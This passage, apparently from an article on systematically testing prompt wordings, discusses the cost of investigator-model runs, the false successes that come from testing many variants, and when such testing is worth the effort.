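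Even this small test takes 80 conversations, and a thorough CHIVE investigation takes roughly 300 to 450 replies. Using Claude Opus 4.6 to find, investigate and check the behaviour costs about $1.90 per case, excluding the cost of running the model under test.

Cheaper models can do the investigator's work for less than a tenth of the price, but the user needs software to send the prompts and count the results. Someone working by hand can run far fewer trials, so they can detect only large effects.

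Testing many guesses also creates false successes. If each useless change has a 5% chance of appearing to work, a user who tries ten of them has about a 40% chance of at least one apparent success, so the wording that does best needs to be tested again on fresh tries. A later update to the model can also make the result out of date.

To follow this procedure, the user also needs a way to recognise a bad answer. That is easy if they asked for the range of a function, but much harder if they asked for advice on a subject they don't know. Someone who can check every answer may not need a better wording unless they plan to use the prompt again.

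The effort therefore makes most sense for a prompt that will run many times, such as one that a company uses to sort customer messages. For a single question, checking the answer itself is usually quicker. Adding up the cost of two phone contracts, for example, takes about a minute.
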